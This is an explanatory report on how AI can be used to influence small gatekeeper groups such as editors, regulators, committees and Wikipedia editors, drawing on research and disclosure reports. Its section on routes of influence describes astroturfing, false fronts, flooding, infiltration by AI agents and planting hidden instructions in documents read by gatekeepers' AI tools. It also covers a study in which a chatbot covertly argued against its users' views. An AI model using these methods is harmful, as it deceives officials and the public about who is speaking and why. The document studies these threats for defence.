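# AI influence aimed at small gatekeeper communities

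## What is a gatekeeper community, and how can AI be used to influence one?

A gatekeeper is a person who decides what a much larger number of people see, use or must follow. Examples include news editors, peer reviewers, Wikipedia administrators, the maintainers of widely used software and the officials who write regulations. Most work in small groups with shared rules and communication channels, such as a journal's reviewers or a standards committee. Such a group, with a few dozen to a few thousand members, is a gatekeeper community. A mass campaign, by contrast, tries to influence a large public directly, usually through social media, advertising or chatbots.

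One network of ChatGPT users tried both in late 2025. To defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, it generated batches of comments and posted them mostly beneath its own articles. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the network's typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. Yet regional news sites in Argentina appear to have run some of the articles. OpenAI could not establish how the sites came to accept them, but each placement presumably required one person's consent, and the article then reached the site's readers under the site's name.

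The same AI wrote the comments and the articles, so the quality of the writing probably does not explain the difference. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI helps with volume and translation but does not solve the problem of distribution. Tweets that OpenAI traced to a single prompt support his point. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. A gatekeeper can provide distribution. Leverage is how much changes downstream when one gatekeeper's decision changes.

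### Older accounts of gatekeeping and capture

The term "gatekeeper" goes back to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who studied how to change what American families ate during the Second World War. Food reached the table through channels such as the shop or the garden, and somebody, usually the housewife, decided what went further at certain points along each channel. Changing a family's diet required understanding that person's reasons. Lewin remarked in 1947 that news items travel through gates in much the same way. David Manning White followed up in 1950 by studying a wire editor, whom he called "Mr. Gates", at a small American newspaper. For a week, the editor kept every agency story he turned down and wrote his reason on it. He used about a tenth of the agency stories he received, and many of his reasons for rejecting the others were matters of taste.

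Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld described a looser kind of intermediary in *Personal Influence* (1955), drawing on interviews with some 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. In their "two-step flow", ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, who pass them on to the people around them. An opinion leader can influence what friends think of a story but, unlike an editor, cannot keep it out of the newspaper.

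When the gatekeeper is a public body, the main worry has been capture, a lasting state in which the body's decisions serve an outside interest or a faction instead of its stated purpose. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The mechanism is a difference in stakes, which Engstrom (2013) also gives as the core of the classic account. A rule may be worth millions to each of five firms but only a few cents to each consumer, so the firms organise and the consumers don't.

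Stigler's theory depends on regulators giving way. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described a form of capture that works even on staff determined to resist. American law requires an agency to consider all the comments it receives on a proposed rule and puts almost no limit on their length or number. A well-funded party can therefore send letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions until the staff can no longer keep up. Poorer groups, who would have pointed out the weaknesses in this material, run out of time and money and leave, so the well-funded party remains without having had to convince anyone. Wagner adds that this can happen without a plan, because the rules reward excess, which benefits the side with more resources.

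*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a "matching grant" of information, political intelligence and labour to carefully selected legislators. It rejects the two earlier accounts of lobbying, as vote buying and as persuasion. Legislators have more goals than their staff have time to pursue. If a lobbyist does the research for one of those goals, progress on it takes less work, and the legislator puts more effort there without having changed their mind. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) adds that policymakers sometimes try to attract this help. If Hall and Deardorff are even partly right, experiments that measure how well AI changes opinions will miss much of what it can do in a legislature.

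### Seven routes of influence

These theories already describe several of the routes by which an outsider can influence a gatekeeper community. Seven routes are worth distinguishing because AI makes a different task easier in each.

Open persuasion means arguing one's case under one's own name. American industries do this with regulators through advisory committees, written comments and hearings, and less formally in meetings and at social gatherings (Tai, 2019). Preparing the case takes less work with AI, because they can use a model to review what a committee member has published and tailor the argument to that member.

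Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying as a subsidy, in which lobbyists supply legislators with useful work. Volunteers give other gatekeepers similar help when they write code for software maintainers, referee papers for journal editors or draft clauses for standards committees. AI reduces the labour needed, so a small group can now offer help that once required a well-staffed lobby.

An outsider can also simulate public or peer opinion. Faking support from ordinary people is called astroturfing, and it is usually done with sockpuppets, which are accounts that one person or team runs while posing as separate people. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help in discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. The plan included using email accounts to pose as foreign residents and send complaints to Japanese politicians. OpenAI reports that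 the model refused, though the wider campaign seems to have gone ahead without it. AI makes it easy to word each of a thousand letters differently instead of reusing a template.

False fronts hide the real sponsor behind an invented journalist, consultancy or research institute, while impersonation uses the identity of a real person or organization. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen online outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also wrote the cover letters to the editors. AI provides the fluent text and the backstories that make these identities believable. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT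 for influence campaigns* (2026) that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled far more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish.

Flooding is sending a community more material than it can check, to exhaust it or distort its picture of opinion. Wagner described it when each extra page still took lawyers' and engineers' time. AI removes most of that work, but the agency has the same duty to consider each page. Staff can narrow the gap by using AI to review the material, but their decisions then depend on how accurately the software processes it.

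Infiltration means joining a community, earning trust and rank, and then using them for a hidden purpose. It is slow because earning trust takes months or years of competent routine work. Until recently, the expense of that work helped protect communities, but an AI agent could do much of it cheaply and under several names at once.

The remaining route is through the AI tools that gatekeepers rely on. An editor who reads a machine summary, or an official who asks a chatbot for background, decides partly based on what the tool returns. An outsider might hide instructions in a submitted document, or publish text where the tool will find it. One planted text can affect every gatekeeper who uses the same tool, so the outsider doesn't have to approach them one at a time. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) describes a less targeted effect, in which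 tools trained on biased or deficient data spread a distorted view of the world to whoever uses them.

Real operations combine these methods. The network that defended Rudnev ran Facebook pages posing as Argentinian news outlets, placed articles on real news sites, and then used fake accounts to post comments citing an article the network had edited.

### Where advocacy ends

Writing to an official, offering an editor an article and drafting text for a committee are ordinary parts of public life. Using AI to help, as when a constituent has a chatbot tidy up a letter, does not make them suspect. These activities stop being legitimate advocacy when they involve coercion, or deception about who is asking, who is paying or how many people agree. The status reports that the police-linked ChatGPT user asked the model to polish describe many examples of coercion, including pressure on dissidents'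 families and false complaints meant to get their social media accounts removed.

An influence operation, in the sense used from here on, is an organised attempt to change opinions or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, has a similar definition that turns on covert activity. Others draw the boundary elsewhere, and the choice matters:

- OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) counts hidden intentions as well as hidden identity. Read strictly, that could take in a lobbyist who gives a real name and keeps quiet about the client's real aim.
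- The Atlantic Council (2021) defines geopolitical influence operations by state backing. A government's open broadcasts would then qualify, and a company that forges letters from citizens would not.
- Hanhijärvi requires coordination, false or knowingly distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. A leak of genuine stolen documents fits this badly, unless one counts the selection as distortion.

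Concealment seems the best test of whether an attempt to influence gatekeepers is illegitimate. An editor or official judges a submission partly by who sent it, so misrepresenting the sender corrupts that evidence even if every sentence in the submission is true. But withholding a name is not in itself deceptive, since Wikipedia lets people edit under pseudonyms and many journals hide authors' names from reviewers. It is deceptive to claim independence while having a sponsor, or to pose as five different people.

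Capture is harder to identify than deception. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, regards the oversight of offshore drilling before the BP oil spill as a clear case, since the industry had great influence over the agency and the agency completely failed to protect the public. But an agency may also adopt an industry's preferred policy because it thinks the policy is right, and the two can look the same from outside. Some scholars also dispute that capture is always bad. Wansley (2019) defends "virtuous capture", in which legislation strengthens rival interest groups until they can win rules that a dominant industry had blocked, and cites air bags and toxic waste as examples. Accused parties also contest the label. OpenAI linked the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community", to ChatGPT accounts in Russia. The institute insists that it is a legitimate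 think tank, though Fortune (2026) found that one of its listed authors did not know it was using her name.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators need a way to compare operations that are still running. Nimmo argued that they cannot, in practice, measure changes of opinion in real time, but can observe how far material has spread from the community where the operators first planted it. His Breakout Scale has six levels, and an operation can move down as well as up.

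| Level | How far the material has spread | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, and only the community where it started | A burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities on any | A pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose accounts reacted only to one another |
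| 3 | Several communities on several platforms, but not the mainstream media | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| 4 | The mainstream media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or leading politicians, who repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior party staff resigned |

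Level 4 usually means that an editor or reporter has published an operation's material, and level 6 often means that an official has acted. As a result, a network with a small audience can rank above one with a much larger audience. OpenAI put a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers at the top of level 3. It put the Rudnev network, whose Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, at the low end of level 4 because of a few articles in regional news outlets. The scale suits operations meant to go viral, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues, and fits less well where wide exposure is not the aim.

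### Who sponsors such influence

States are the most visible sponsors in these cases, and a state is rarely a single actor. Hanhijärvi counts Communist Party organs, government agencies, the army, and public and private companies among those involved in China's propaganda and disinformation abroad. The police-linked effort that OpenAI describes employed at least hundreds of people.

Much of the work is done for hire. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that looked like the work of a marketing company. NPR reports that the seven invented journalists also appeared to come from a commercial firm, which OpenAI could not identify. When a client works through a public relations or marketing firm, exposing the firm may not reveal the client. A user linked to the Russian network with the large Telegram channel drew up proposals for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious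 of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

Companies have their own motives for influencing gatekeepers, as the industries Stigler and Wagner described did. It is often unclear whether a particular case belongs here. For example, Rijo (2026), in *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist*, reports that Entrepreneur, Forbes and CIO ran pieces by finance and cryptocurrency writers whose existence the trade publication Press Gazette could not verify. Two agencies named as the writers' employers deny having employed them, and nobody has yet shown who was behind the bylines.

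The sponsor can also be a faction within the community. A circle of reviewers who favour one school of thought, or a group of Wikipedia editors with a shared cause, already has the standing that an outsider would have to fake. AI lets them do more drafting, arguing and monitoring. They can do this under their usual names and need to hide only that they are acting together.

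## Are officials and experts harder to persuade than the public?

Officials and experts do not seem much harder to persuade than other people when shown credible evidence on a question they have not yet settled. The evidence is mixed on contested questions, where many have already taken a side. Most of this evidence comes from studies of human persuaders. The large experiments with AI recruited ordinary adults, so it takes some inference to conclude how well AI would persuade officials and experts.

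The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used this division to ask whether chatbots can persuade voters at a lower cost than ordinary campaigning. It also helps us compare the public with gatekeepers. Ordinary people are quite open to an AI's arguments once they are talking to it, but getting them to talk to it is hard. Editors and regulators have to look at much of what they are sent, so the main doubt is whether they will believe it.

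### AI persuasion in paid experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) provide the benchmark for the public in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model arguing for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

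Most attempts to influence a gatekeeper arrive as a document, so the results for participants who only read a message may be more relevant than the results for those who talked to a model. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that reading a 200-word message had an effect of 6.1 points when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models had effects 2.9 and 3.6 points larger, so the short message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

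Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. This is a reason to doubt that AI's main advantage with gatekeepers will come from studying them individually. But the models in these tests worked from a participant's initial opinion, the reasons they gave for it and, in some versions, details such as age and party. A lobbyist can also find out what decision an official faces next week and what the official has published on the subject, and that information may be more useful.

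Facts worked better than tailoring. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But accuracy fell with the fact-heavy instructions, under which 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than a cause of the added persuasiveness, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

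*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or in competitions. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues by vote, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. AI was more persuasive than every group. The figures below are points on the same scale of agreement, and the shifts are measured against a chat about a non-political subject.

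| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth of online workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Speed seems to explain the AI's advantage. It sent replies of 294 words almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it for eight hours. The AI also changed what people did with their own money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised funds for the charity for seven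 years.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

AI has also been more persuasive than political advertising, which is easier to beat than a champion debater. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

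### Getting the message to the public

All of these experiments guaranteed that participants received the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and had registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for a month, until it was familiar. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

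The eight-week covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary in the group. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by one, too little to distinguish from zero.

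Covert persuasion failed at both of Zaller's steps. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never encountered it. Those who did changed their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

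Real mass campaigns do not pay anyone to listen. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as Americans and complained on X that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. The first group's planning was fairly sophisticated. Its operators asked ChatGPT to polish a work report that covered trustworthy everyday personas, Facebook advertising, backup accounts and ways to avoid detection. Yet most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity at level 1 of the Breakout Scale.

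That result is typical of the campaigns that investigators have exposed. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review for the research firm Graphika, covers nine operations, most of them aligned with Russia or China. AI made the operations faster and larger, but the material was often poor, with clumsy grammar, badly synchronised lips and prompts left in published articles. Few people outside the operators' own networks reacted to it. One set of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels collected 120 million views, but some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

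This evidence has two weaknesses. Engagement counts only the people who react, and some who don't react may still read and believe a post. The French agency that tracks foreign interference reported that one of the nine operations, a Russian network of fake news sites called CopyCop, was very visible even though its posts drew minimal engagement. Investigators are also more likely to find clumsy operations than careful ones, so the average quality of exposed campaigns probably understates what the best operators can do. Still, these weaknesses are too small to explain the gap between a nine-point shift in a paid conversation and a post that nobody answers, so a mass campaign's main problem is getting anyone to listen.

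### Experiments on officials

Some of the best evidence on officials comes from two experiments with Brazilian local politicians, mainly mayors, in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). These mayors' beliefs matter because they have real power over policy in areas such as preschools and preventive health.

The first experiment measured beliefs. It involved 764 officials, who estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then learned the result of a randomly chosen study and estimated again. The researchers described the change with a simple formula:

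new estimate = (1 − π) × old estimate + π × study result

Here π is the weight that the official gives to the study, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its result outright). The average was about one-third, so an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read about a study that found 0.1 would end up near 0.3.

Officials varied widely around the average. About 28% did not change their answers at all, 15% moved away from the study's result and 13% overshot it, although some of this is due to rounding, because they could answer only in steps of 0.1. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones. They were also willing to give up lottery tickets worth roughly $36, on average, to learn one result.

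The second experiment measured decisions. The researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute talk on research about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local tax officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32% were, and attending the talk raised that figure by ten percentage points. The average increase across all invited mayors, including the majority who didn't attend, must have been about four points.

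This is a large effect for one short talk, but the conditions were favourable. The letters were cheap and simple, and they served a goal that most mayors already had. Part of the effect may have come from the reminder about unpaid taxes or from the policy recommendation itself, rather than from the research findings. The mayors also had good reason to trust the hosts, their own national association and researchers from well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues caution that mayors might respond differently to a think tank or a news report. The experiments do not show how large the effect would be without that trust, which a front group would have to gain by posing as a credible source.

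Would people who work with evidence every day be harder to mislead? Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this with 400 people, most of whom they found at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were either staff of aid agencies or researchers. In theory, the weight that a person gives to a study should depend on how uncertain they were before and how noisy the study is:

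π = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study)

A precise study should therefore change minds more than an imprecise one. To test this, Vivalt and Coville asked participants how likely they thought each possible effect of a programme was. They then showed participants hypothetical results that were better or worse than expected, with wide, narrow or no margins of error, and asked again.

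Participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad news and paid too little attention to the margins of error. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than someone following the formula would, and to be too sure of it. The researchers in the sample were not significantly less biased than the policymakers. With only about 84 policymakers, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that expertise protects strongly against these biases. The good-news result is less certain because Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and found little sign of it.

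Policymakers began with higher expectations of the programmes than researchers did, and were more confident in those expectations despite knowing less about the programmes. That confidence should make them harder to persuade, because in the formula a person who is already sure has a small variance and gives the study little weight. Overconfidence would reduce the influence of misleading and correct reports on officials equally.

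Politicians also have some of the public's other weaknesses. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer et al., 2018) compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and ordinary citizens performed on experimental decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors. They were more likely to stick with a failing project because of what they had already spent, and more attached to any option described as the existing policy. The wording of a problem also strongly affected the risks they were willing to take. The choices were hypothetical and the experiment did not try to change anyone's opinion, but the results suggest that politicians are easier to persuade to defend an existing policy than to oppose it.

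Experiments on actual votes have had mixed results. Daniel Bergan (2009) randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill, and those who received them were more likely to vote for it. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer found no effect of lobbying in any of four field experiments in two state legislatures. Both results are weak evidence about legislators' beliefs, because a legislator can vote for a bill without thinking it is a good one.

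Chance may explain part of the disagreement, since a legislature has few members and an experiment on it can easily miss a moderate effect. The messages may also have carried different information. An email from a voter gives a legislator information about the next election, while the legislator may have already heard a lobbyist's argument. If so, an operation would gain more by impersonating voters than by making good arguments. Hall and Deardorff's subsidy account would also explain why the Brazilian mayors responded, since the talk helped them with a goal they already had.

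### Would AI persuade a gatekeeper?

The AI experiments described above all tried to persuade members of the public. Researchers have sent AI-written emails to state legislators and given AI feedback to peer reviewers, but they measured replies and revisions, not changes of opinion. Hjort's research on mayors and Vivalt's research on policymakers show that officials respond to evidence, and they would probably also respond to evidence prepared by AI. It is less clear how strongly they would respond, because a gatekeeper's situation differs from a survey participant's in several ways.

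Knowledge should help gatekeepers resist. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, but even the better-informed participants were not specialists. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of an AI's claims that were false and whether participants felt it had lied. A specialist might be much better at catching errors. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 experiments, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and roughly 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. A referee or technical regulator needs to recognise only one of these errors to start doubting the other claims.

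This protection has limits. A careful operator can tell the model to use only true claims, and would probably lose little persuasive power, since persuasion depended on the number of claims and making things up did not help. A one-sided selection of facts is much harder to catch than an error. Many gatekeepers also decide on matters outside their field. A legislator who is an authority on farming may have to vote on medical devices, about which they know roughly as much as any other educated adult.

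Officials are also more accountable than survey respondents, who can move a slider without consequences. An official may have to defend a decision before colleagues, voters or a court, and a convinced committee member still has to win over the others. Public commitments add to the resistance, because a politician who has voted against a bill faces political consequences for changing sides even if the argument is good. Disagreement alone was not much of an obstacle among the public. In the 2025 experiments, people who began by disagreeing moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for everyone, though they had more room to move and no voting record to defend.

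Lack of time can make officials easier to persuade. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in the study's sample. Convincing the adviser who writes a minister's briefing may therefore be enough to change what the minister believes, and the adviser is less publicly committed to any position. The Brazilian mayors were willing to give something up to see research on children's programmes, yet many had apparently never looked for it. Anyone who gives such people a clear summary has a good chance of shaping what they think, because few rival summaries will reach them.

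The covert chatbot failed because it had to wait for an opening, which is also much less of an obstacle with officials and experts. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which fewer than 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. An official who asks a chatbot for background on basic income raises the subject directly and wants a long answer. But people who bring up politics themselves tend to be the most engaged, and Velez and colleagues note that their attitudes are usually the hardest to change.

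Finally, a gatekeeper's change of mind does not need to last as long as a voter's. AI's effect on opinions fades, which is a serious weakness for a campaign that starts long before an election, but officials need to hold the new view only until they decide. More than a year after the talk in Brazil, the extra reminder letters were still going out, whether or not the mayors remembered the studies behind them. A published article or an adopted rule also stays in place until somebody reverses it.

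## When does influencing a few people achieve more than reaching millions?

Even if an official is no easier to persuade than a voter, more may follow when the official changes course. Whether that makes a small group the better target depends on the numbers, and a simple model helps to compare them:

expected effect = people reached × chance that each changes a decision × leverage − cost of effort − cost of exposure

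People count as reached only if they take in the message, and it must change their decisions, not just their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a voter who adopts a view in a survey may still not vote. In a vote, leverage is the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome, multiplied by what the outcome is worth to the sponsor. Effort covers money and time. The expected damage from exposure is the chance that somebody uncovers the operation, multiplied by the harm that would do.

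AI changes these quantities unevenly. It reduces effort the most, because a model can research a person and write to them with little human work. It probably also raises the chance of changing a decision, given that it out-persuaded champion debaters. It does less to increase the number of people reached, because people have limited attention however much text AI produces. Leverage hardly changes, because it depends on an institution's rules and on how many people rely on that institution. AI could raise or lower the risk of exposure, because fluent writing removes some clues but each extra false identity creates another chance for a mistake.

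### A committee of twelve

Suppose that twelve committee members vote on a motion that needs seven votes, and that each independently has a 50% chance of favouring it. The twelve can vote in 4,096 equally likely ways, and 1,586 of these include at least seven votes in favour, so the motion passes 38.7% of the time. *Voting in the European Union* describes this share as the Coleman index, a measure of how readily a body can act. For any other probability p, the chance of passing is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of

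C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of twelve. If an influence operation raises each member's probability to 55%, the motion passes 52.7% of the time, a gain of 14 percentage points.

Suppose a public campaign in a national referendum with 50 million voters reaches 2% of them and raises support among those it reaches by the same five points. The total vote in favour rises by 0.1 point, or 50,000 votes. How much this changes the chance of winning depends on how close the contest is. If forecasters expect a tie and their forecasts have a standard deviation of two points, the extra votes raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52%.

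| | Committee | Referendum |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 12 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that each changes a vote | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that one vote decides the outcome | 22.6% | About 1 in 2.5 million |
| Gain in the chance of winning | About 14 points | About 2 points |

A committee member's vote decides the outcome when exactly six of the other eleven vote in favour, which happens 22.6% of the time. Multiplying the first three figures for the committee gives 13.5 points. This is slightly below the exact answer because each vote becomes a little more likely to decide the outcome as the other members become more likely to vote in favour.

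Ignoring costs, then, the committee is the better target unless the sponsor cares more than seven times as much about the referendum. The sponsor could easily care that much more if the committee is deciding a technical standard and the referendum is deciding a country's constitution.

### How the assumptions affect the result

The example assumes that members decide independently, that they start evenly divided, that the operation reaches all of them and that their vote is final. The five-point shift is also a guess, since no experiment has measured how far AI moves a committee member's vote. Changing the other assumptions usually makes the gain smaller:

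| Version of the example | Passes before | Passes after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.7% | 52.7% | 14.0 |
| Members vote in three blocs of four | 50.0% | 57.5% | 7.5 |
| Everyone follows one leader | 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| Each member starts at 20% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.0 |
| An outside official vetoes half of all motions | 19.4% | 26.3% | 7.0 |
| An appeal body overturns three motions in ten | 27.1% | 36.9% | 9.8 |
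| The motion needs all twelve votes | 0.02% | 0.08% | Under 0.1 |

Correlated votes reduce the gain because the effects of twelve separate nudges no longer accumulate. But they also reduce the work, because if everyone follows one leader, an operator who persuades only that leader gets the full five points. *Voting in the European Union* similarly notes that, for parliaments, indices of this kind measure potential power and ignore differences in party discipline.

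Correlation matters even more for the public vote. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) describes Lionel Penrose's law that, when voters decide independently, the chance that one vote is decisive falls only with the square root of the number of voters. Quadrupling the number of voters therefore halves each voter's chance. If 50 million people voted by tossing coins, the result would almost always be within 0.02 percentage points of a tie, and a campaign that shifted the result by 0.1 points would almost always win. Real results vary far more because the same news and parties influence millions of people together. A model that treated all votes as independent would therefore greatly overstate the power of mass campaigns.

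The starting position in the example is close to the best one for the operator. When a committee leans heavily against a motion, a small push achieves almost nothing. The same is true of a referendum. If forecasters expect 47% in favour, the extra 0.1 point raises the chance of winning only from 6.7% to 7.4%. However, an operator who targets committees can search hundreds for one that is evenly divided, while a country holds few national votes.

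Vetoes and unanimity rules make it harder for someone to push a motion through but easier to block one, because a single member's objection may be enough. Appeals protect against both kinds of influence if the appeal body examines the question afresh and the operator has not influenced it too.

### Measured leverage: the Wikipedia experiments

In the committee example, leverage follows from the voting rule. Researchers have measured leverage in the field on Wikipedia, where volunteer editors decide what stays in the articles. An article's effect on the outside world shows how much depends on those decisions. Three teams prepared new material, posted a randomly chosen half of it and looked for changes outside Wikipedia.

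*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) tested whether Wikipedia articles influence what scientists write. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles, at a cost of $100 each, on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, such as the synthesis of hydrastine. The researchers posted half of them in January 2015 and kept the rest as a control group. They then compared the wording of both sets with that of chemistry papers published three to nine months later. Similarity averaged about 1.48%, and papers moved 0.033 percentage points closer to the posted articles than to the unposted ones. This average effect is small because most chemistry papers have little to do with any one topic. The effect was largest among the papers closest in subject, and from these Thompson and Hanley estimated that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent.

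The figure of 250 is a rough calculation that assumes the effect falls on the most similar 4% of papers and that papers in other publishers' journals were affected as Elsevier's were. "Influence" here means a slight change in wording, which was strongest in introductions and weaker in methods sections, so Wikipedia may have affected how chemists described their field more than what they did in the laboratory. A second set of 45 articles, on econometrics, attracted less than a thirtieth as many views and was too small a test to be conclusive.

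Being cited on Wikipedia also seemed to bring other papers more citations. Works cited in the posted articles received 91% more citations than those cited in the unposted ones under two statistical models, though the difference was not significant under a third. Thompson and Hanley compare their results with a natural experiment at the New York Times. During a strike in 1978, its journalists kept writing about medical studies, but the newspaper could not publish their articles. Phillips and colleagues later found that publishing such an article itself increased the study's citations by about 73% in the first year. The newspaper's choice of what to print thus affected what specialists cited, even though they had access to the medical journal.

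Judges are supposed to rely on legal sources, so they might seem better protected. For *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (2024), Thompson, Luo and colleagues had law students and staff write Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. They matched the decisions in pairs by year, area of law and past citations, and posted one article from each pair. Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases at the time, so the new ones had little competition.

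A posted article raised citations of the decision by 0.12 a month, or 23%, but the overall result was only marginally significant. The effect came entirely from the High Court, where citations rose by 66%. Thompson and colleagues found no significant change in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. The High Court had the heaviest workload and one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. Lack of time may explain the difference, although the experiment did not vary workloads.

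The wording of judgments also became more like that of the articles, even when the researchers excluded passages that the articles quoted from the original decisions. Citations that supported the judge's conclusion increased, while citations to cases that the judge distinguished from the present one did not clearly change. This pattern suggests that judges or their staff were reading Wikipedia themselves, but the researchers could not see the lawyers' filings, so they could not rule out that the influence came through the lawyers. They also did not test whether the articles changed who won any case, and a changed verdict would be stronger evidence of leverage than an extra citation.

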